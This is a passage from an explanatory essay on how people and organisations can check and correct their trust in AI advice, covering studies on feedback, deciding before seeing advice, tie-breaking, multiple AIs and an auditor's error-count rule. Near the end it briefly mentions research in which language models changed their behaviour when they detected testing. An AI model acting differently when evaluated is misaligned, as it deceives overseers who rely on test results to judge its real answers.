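That record covers only diagnosis, however, and is little evidence of whether the same doctor should follow an AI's advice on leaving her husband. Nobody has counted how often such advice turns out to be right, so this is where misplaced deference, or following advice further than its accuracy warrants, is hardest to detect. The research on when people prefer AI suggests that they will be warier of it on personal questions, but good answers on other subjects may make them less wary.

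## What could correct misplaced trust in AI advice?

Azande could excuse the oracle's failures, forgot many of them, and never learned which of its warnings were needless. Nobody could overrule the king's oracle. People who take advice from AI can address all of these problems by changing how they record and check the advice. Researchers have tested some ways of doing so, with mixed results.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as a mistake

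People can usually find a reason not to count a prediction after it has failed, so it should help to write down what they asked the AI, what it answered, and what would make the answer wrong before the outcome is known. For example, if a minister's office asks an AI whether parliament will pass a bill by the end of June, it also needs to decide in advance how to count the answer if the minister withdraws the bill in May. It should probably mark the question as untested, not as a success.

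A written record can also make it harder to excuse a wrong answer by blaming the prompt. The first answer to the original question still counts if someone rewords the question, and the new answer gets its own entry.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies a similar idea to social science research done with AI. Researchers make certain decisions before they can see the estimates that depend on them, so they can't pick whichever option gives the result they like. The paper argues that such a workflow can greatly reduce failures, but it did not measure how long the researchers spent on each decision or what they looked at. Nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary users make fewer excuses for a chatbot if they write down the criteria first. Doing so would probably help most with dated predictions, since it is much harder to say beforehand what would show that someone was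 wrong to forgive his brother.

### Telling people when the AI was wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people can learn how far to trust a chatbot if somebody keeps telling them the right answers. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answers to argue for. In the third experiment, the chatbot was right about all of the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

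| The chatbot's first four answers | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Four mistakes in a row greatly reduced students' trust in the chatbot when they received feedback on its answers. Without feedback, the mistakes had no detectable effect (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). But when the chatbot had been right four times, students who knew this were much more likely to accept its wrong fifth answer than students who knew nothing about its record. Trusting a source with a good record is reasonable, but the record did not help students notice that this particular answer was wrong.

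Feedback also worked less well when students were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, they had little confidence in their answers to the fifth question, and 61% of them ended up agreeing with a chatbot that had been wrong on all four previous questions. This is worrying because people mostly ask AI about things they don't know. Somebody had instructed this chatbot to mislead the students. Those who got feedback realised that it was often wrong, but they thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as deliberate instructions.

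Pay and feedback did not eliminate misplaced trust in the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Even with both, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 85% of the puzzles when it was right and only 41% when it was wrong.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside a laboratory may come late or never, and is often hard to interpret. For example, a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to a chatbot's advice about the covering letter.

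An organisation that uses AI should log the answers it gets and later check what happened. If it can't check them all, it should choose some at random when the AI gives them, before anyone knows how they will turn out. Neither complaints nor satisfied customers' reviews can show how often the AI is right, because complaints leave out the successes and the reviews leave out the failures.

The log is far more useful if colleagues pool their entries. One person who checks five answers learns very little, but 200 people who each check five have a thousand results to learn from. They should keep different kinds of question separate, since an AI that summarises laws well may be poor at predicting votes. The log should also let them record that they don't know whether an answer was right.

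### Deciding before seeing the advice

To find out what people would have done without the AI, someone has to ask for their own answer before they see the AI's, because a log of the AI's answers does not include that information. Researchers have also hoped that answering first will make people less likely to accept a wrong answer from the AI, since they will have already thought about the question.

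Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others used designs that psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which pushed them to think first, for example by making them wait for the suggestion.

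When the AI was wrong, people who simply saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, while people made to think first followed it 48% of the time. On these questions, 8% of the first group's answers and 27% of the second group's named the right ingredient. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so making people think first removed less than half of the harm from the wrong suggestions. Across all the questions, both groups with AI did about equally well, and both did better than people without it.

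Whether a prompt helps people judge AI output depends on its design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two kinds of prompt on people who were checking AI-generated plans and drafts for errors. People prompted about the plan's assumptions judged the work most accurately, while those given a "what if" prompt did worse than people given no prompt.

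In other experiments, deciding first made little difference to the final result. For *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 86 participants sometimes saw the AI's answer with the photographs. At other times they decided first and saw its answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

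| Outcome, as a share of all decisions | AI's answer shown at once | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer from the AI | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no warning | – | 1.9% |
| Correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer led people to accept fewer wrong answers from it, but could not help when the person and the AI had made the same mistake. These shared mistakes were more common than the wrong answers people accepted from the AI. An office that investigates only disagreements would miss them too, so it should also check a sample of cases where everyone agreed.

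*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that tested whether doctors do better seeing an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. It gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to work as a colleague. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Doctors who worked out their own opinion first scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, although doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored 87% on its own.

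The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before it considered the doctor's opinion, but it did not do this reliably. In a sample of 58 cases, they compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the three that a doctor had first suggested. The AI's list included all three in 48% of the cases where it had seen the doctor's opinion, but in only 3% of those where it had not. The AI's agreement was therefore poor evidence that the doctor was right. To get two independent opinions, the doctor has to write hers down and keep it from the AI until the AI has answered.

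Even two independent opinions don't reveal what would have happened if somebody had ignored a warning. To find out, people have to ignore some warnings, chosen at random. Suppose a city uses an AI to predict which applicants will waste a small community grant, and turns down everyone it flags. It could fund 40 of the flagged applicants, chosen at random, and compare them with the other applicants, of whom one in ten wastes the money. If four of the 40 waste it, the warnings are worthless, but if 20 do, the warnings are useful.

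Experimenters have not tested this method on AI advice because they usually ask questions whose answers they already know, so they have not needed it. It is suitable only when a mistake would do little harm. If an AI warns that a bridge will collapse, keeping the bridge open to test the warning would be too dangerous, but an engineer can inspect it and check whether the reasons for the warning are sound.

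### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust an AI too little. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and whether offenders would be arrested again. The AIs were right 77% of the time, but people mostly stuck to their first answer. They took the AI's advice only 34% of the time when they disagreed with it and it was right, and rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong.

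Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, the method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

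The researchers formed these pairs on a computer from answers that individuals had already given. A real tie-breaker might know which colleague she was about to contradict, and that could affect her answer.

The method can also make things much worse if the AI is far better than the people. If *h* is each person's chance of being right and *a* is the AI's, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the final answer is right is

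*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

The three terms cover the case in which the first person and the AI are both right, and the two cases in which only one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees. With *h* and *a* both at 75%, the result is 84%, better than either alone. But on the hard diagnostic cases, Microsoft's system scored 83% and doctors with reference works scored 36%. If tie-breakers did no better than those doctors, the method would be right only 51% of the time. They would probably do somewhat better, because choosing between two diagnoses is easier than thinking of one. Still, most of the disagreements would come from the doctors' mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, 2026), an earlier mathematical analysis, found that the method has the greatest advantage when people and AI are about equally accurate and do not make too many of the same mistakes.

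It is hard to make people reject bad advice without also making them reject good advice. In the experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. If people had overridden the AI at random, three-quarters would have been mistakes, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to reject. With one version of the interface, people followed more of the right advice than with another (77% versus 68%) but caught fewer of the errors (35% versus 44%).

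Whether it is worse to reject good advice or to follow bad advice depends on what people do when they reject it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses community health workers in India, who can fall back on their training and their supervisors. If a worker rejects a correct answer, her patient still gets the usual care, but accepting a wrong answer could do harm. This is a good reason for caution when the usual care is good, but a weaker one for a doctor who would otherwise miss two diagnoses in three. A useful log therefore records the good advice people rejected as well as the bad advice they followed.

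### Asking another AI

Someone who doubts an AI can ask a different one, and a disagreement at least shows that one of them is wrong.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied what people do with such disagreements. Each of their 348 participants made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five simulated AIs, each right 70% of the time. One task was to guess from a short profile whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. On that task, the results for people with three AIs show both a benefit and a drawback of a dissenting opinion.

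| | All three AIs agreed | One AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| People kept their own right answer when most of the AIs were wrong | 21% | 60% |
| People switched to the right answer when most of the AIs were right | 90% | 46% |

So a dissenting AI made people trust the majority less, whether or not the majority was right. Using three AIs instead of one raised people's overall accuracy on this task from about 71% to 74%. Five gave no clear further improvement, and when the five split three to two, their advice did not make people significantly more accurate.

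*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found something similar among teams who answered questions with help from two AIs. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one AI was right. If one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the other's correct advice 64.5% of the time. People seem to use a second AI partly to find support for what they already think.

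Agreement between AIs means little if they share the same mistakes, as with the five personas in the app Moot. Even models from different companies may have learned the same error. A log can show how often two AIs were wrong together. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 15%, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

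None of these experiments tested who should do the checking. The argument for an independent checker is mostly common sense, because a company wants to sell its AI and an official who recommended it does not want to look foolish. Another reason is that the students could not tell a mistaken chatbot from one instructed to mislead them. Users see only the answers, so someone else needs to be able to inspect the instructions.

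### Why known answers are not enough

The quickest way to check an AI is to ask it questions whose answers the user already knows, which will catch one that is badly broken. But a user who trusts AI can respond to a failure by waiting for the next version, much as Azande replaced a packet of poison that failed the moon test. He can guard against this by keeping the old results and checking whether new versions do better on the questions he cares about.

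Passing such a test is even less informative. An AI that is right 75% of the time will answer four questions in a row correctly 32% of the time. A longer test is better, but the questions people can check tend to be easier than the ones they need advice on. An AI could correctly answer a hundred questions about how parliament works and still be poor at predicting what parliament will do.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot argued for the right answer to four questions and then for a wrong answer to a fifth, on which the 24 students had little confidence. It persuaded all but one of them. They could not have predicted this from the first four answers, because the researchers had decided separately what the chatbot should argue on each question. Everett and colleagues mention research in which language models changed their behaviour when there was evidence that they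 were being tested. If an AI can detect test questions, its results on them may not show how it answers real ones.

Asking an AI the same question again can expose a contradiction, but the AI can also repeat a mistake. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), some people became more confident after ChatGPT gave them the same answer several times. People also became more confident after checking its sources, which is a better reason for confidence than repetition.

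Questions with known answers are still useful as a quick check before anyone relies on a new version of an AI system. To learn how good its advice is, somebody has to follow up on the questions people actually ask and see how the advice turned out.

### Fifty answers from a leader's adviser

Suppose a prime minister's office uses an AI adviser, and an auditor logs 50 of its predictions that will soon prove right or wrong, such as whether a party will support a bill or a union will accept an offer. The office would be happy with an adviser that is right 90% of the time but not one that is right only 75% of the time. Before the first prediction, the auditor has to decide how many errors will lead to an investigation.

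If the answers are independent, meaning that one error does not make another more likely, she can work out what each rule would do.

| Errors out of 50 that lead to an investigation | Chance of catching an adviser that is right 75% of the time | Chance of wrongly flagging one that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 95% | 12% |
| 9 or more | 91% | 6% |
| 10 or more | 84% | 2% |

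A threshold of nine errors is a sensible compromise. It would almost always catch an adviser that is no better than a coin toss, but it would have only a 69% chance of catching one that is right 80% of the time. The auditor can act as soon as the ninth error comes in, without waiting for all 50 answers.

The rule is much less reliable if the errors come in groups. Suppose the 50 answers are five predictions about each of ten bills, and the adviser gets either all five right or all five wrong for each bill. The rule would then catch the worse adviser only 76% of the time and wrongly flag the better one 26% of the time, because the 50 answers are closer to ten pieces of evidence than to 50.

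The rule can also fail when the AI is replaced. If the auditor restarts her count with each new version, and a new version arrives after every 20 answers, an adviser that is right 75% of the time will reach nine errors on only about 4% of versions. She should therefore keep a running total for the whole service as well as a separate count for each version. If the new versions are better, the separate counts will eventually show it.

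Nine errors are enough reason to investigate the adviser but not to switch it off. If only one in 20 such advisers is right 75% of the time and the rest are right 90% of the time, more than half of those that the rule flags will be good ones that had bad luck. The auditor should check whether the errors have something in common and test any excuse that the office or the company offers. She should also log the predictions of the prime minister's human advisers on the same questions. If those advisers are right 60% of the time, an AI that is right 75% of the time is still an improvement.

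The log should belong to someone who neither sells the AI nor depends on it, such as a national audit office or an inspector who reports to parliament. It should record questions and answers automatically, since staff might otherwise submit only the ones that make the AI look good. The auditor needs clearance to read secret questions, but can publish the number of errors without publishing the questions. In the Zande courts, one official could put the prince's questions to the oracle and report its verdicts unchecked. So that the auditor doesn't have the same power, a second person should re-mark a random sample of the answers. Even then, a minister could ask his most sensitive questions on his own phone, where they would not be logged.

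Staff should also word the questions so that they don't hint at what the prime minister wants to hear. For a random sample of decisions, she could write down what she would do before she sees the AI's advice. This takes time that leaders often don't have. When Shaw and Nave gave people only 30 seconds for each puzzle, accuracy without the chatbot fell from 47% to 33%, so a hurried first opinion might not be much of a check.

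Many of the questions that matter most to a government take years to answer. If the AI recommends a training scheme that should raise employment within ten years, the office can ask it to predict how many people will enrol by spring and how many will finish the course. If these predictions fail, the reasoning behind the scheme was probably wrong somewhere, though the scheme may not raise employment even if they succeed. The auditor can check the advice's facts and sources immediately, but she should leave the main prediction open until there is a result, and publish the number of open predictions so that nobody counts them as successes.

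Sometimes experts will disagree about whether the advice was good. Everett and colleagues faced this problem because most of their questions had no single right answer. Doctors marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing whether a colleague or the AI had written them. Two doctors marked each case and discussed it if their scores differed by more than two points. Their marks agreed closely, but economists or diplomats might agree less about a policy.

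If they still disagree after marking the answers separately, the auditor should record the answer as disputed and total the errors both with and without it. With six clear errors and five disputed answers, the total could be from six to eleven. The limit of nine falls inside that range, so she would need to log more answers before she could say whether the adviser had passed.
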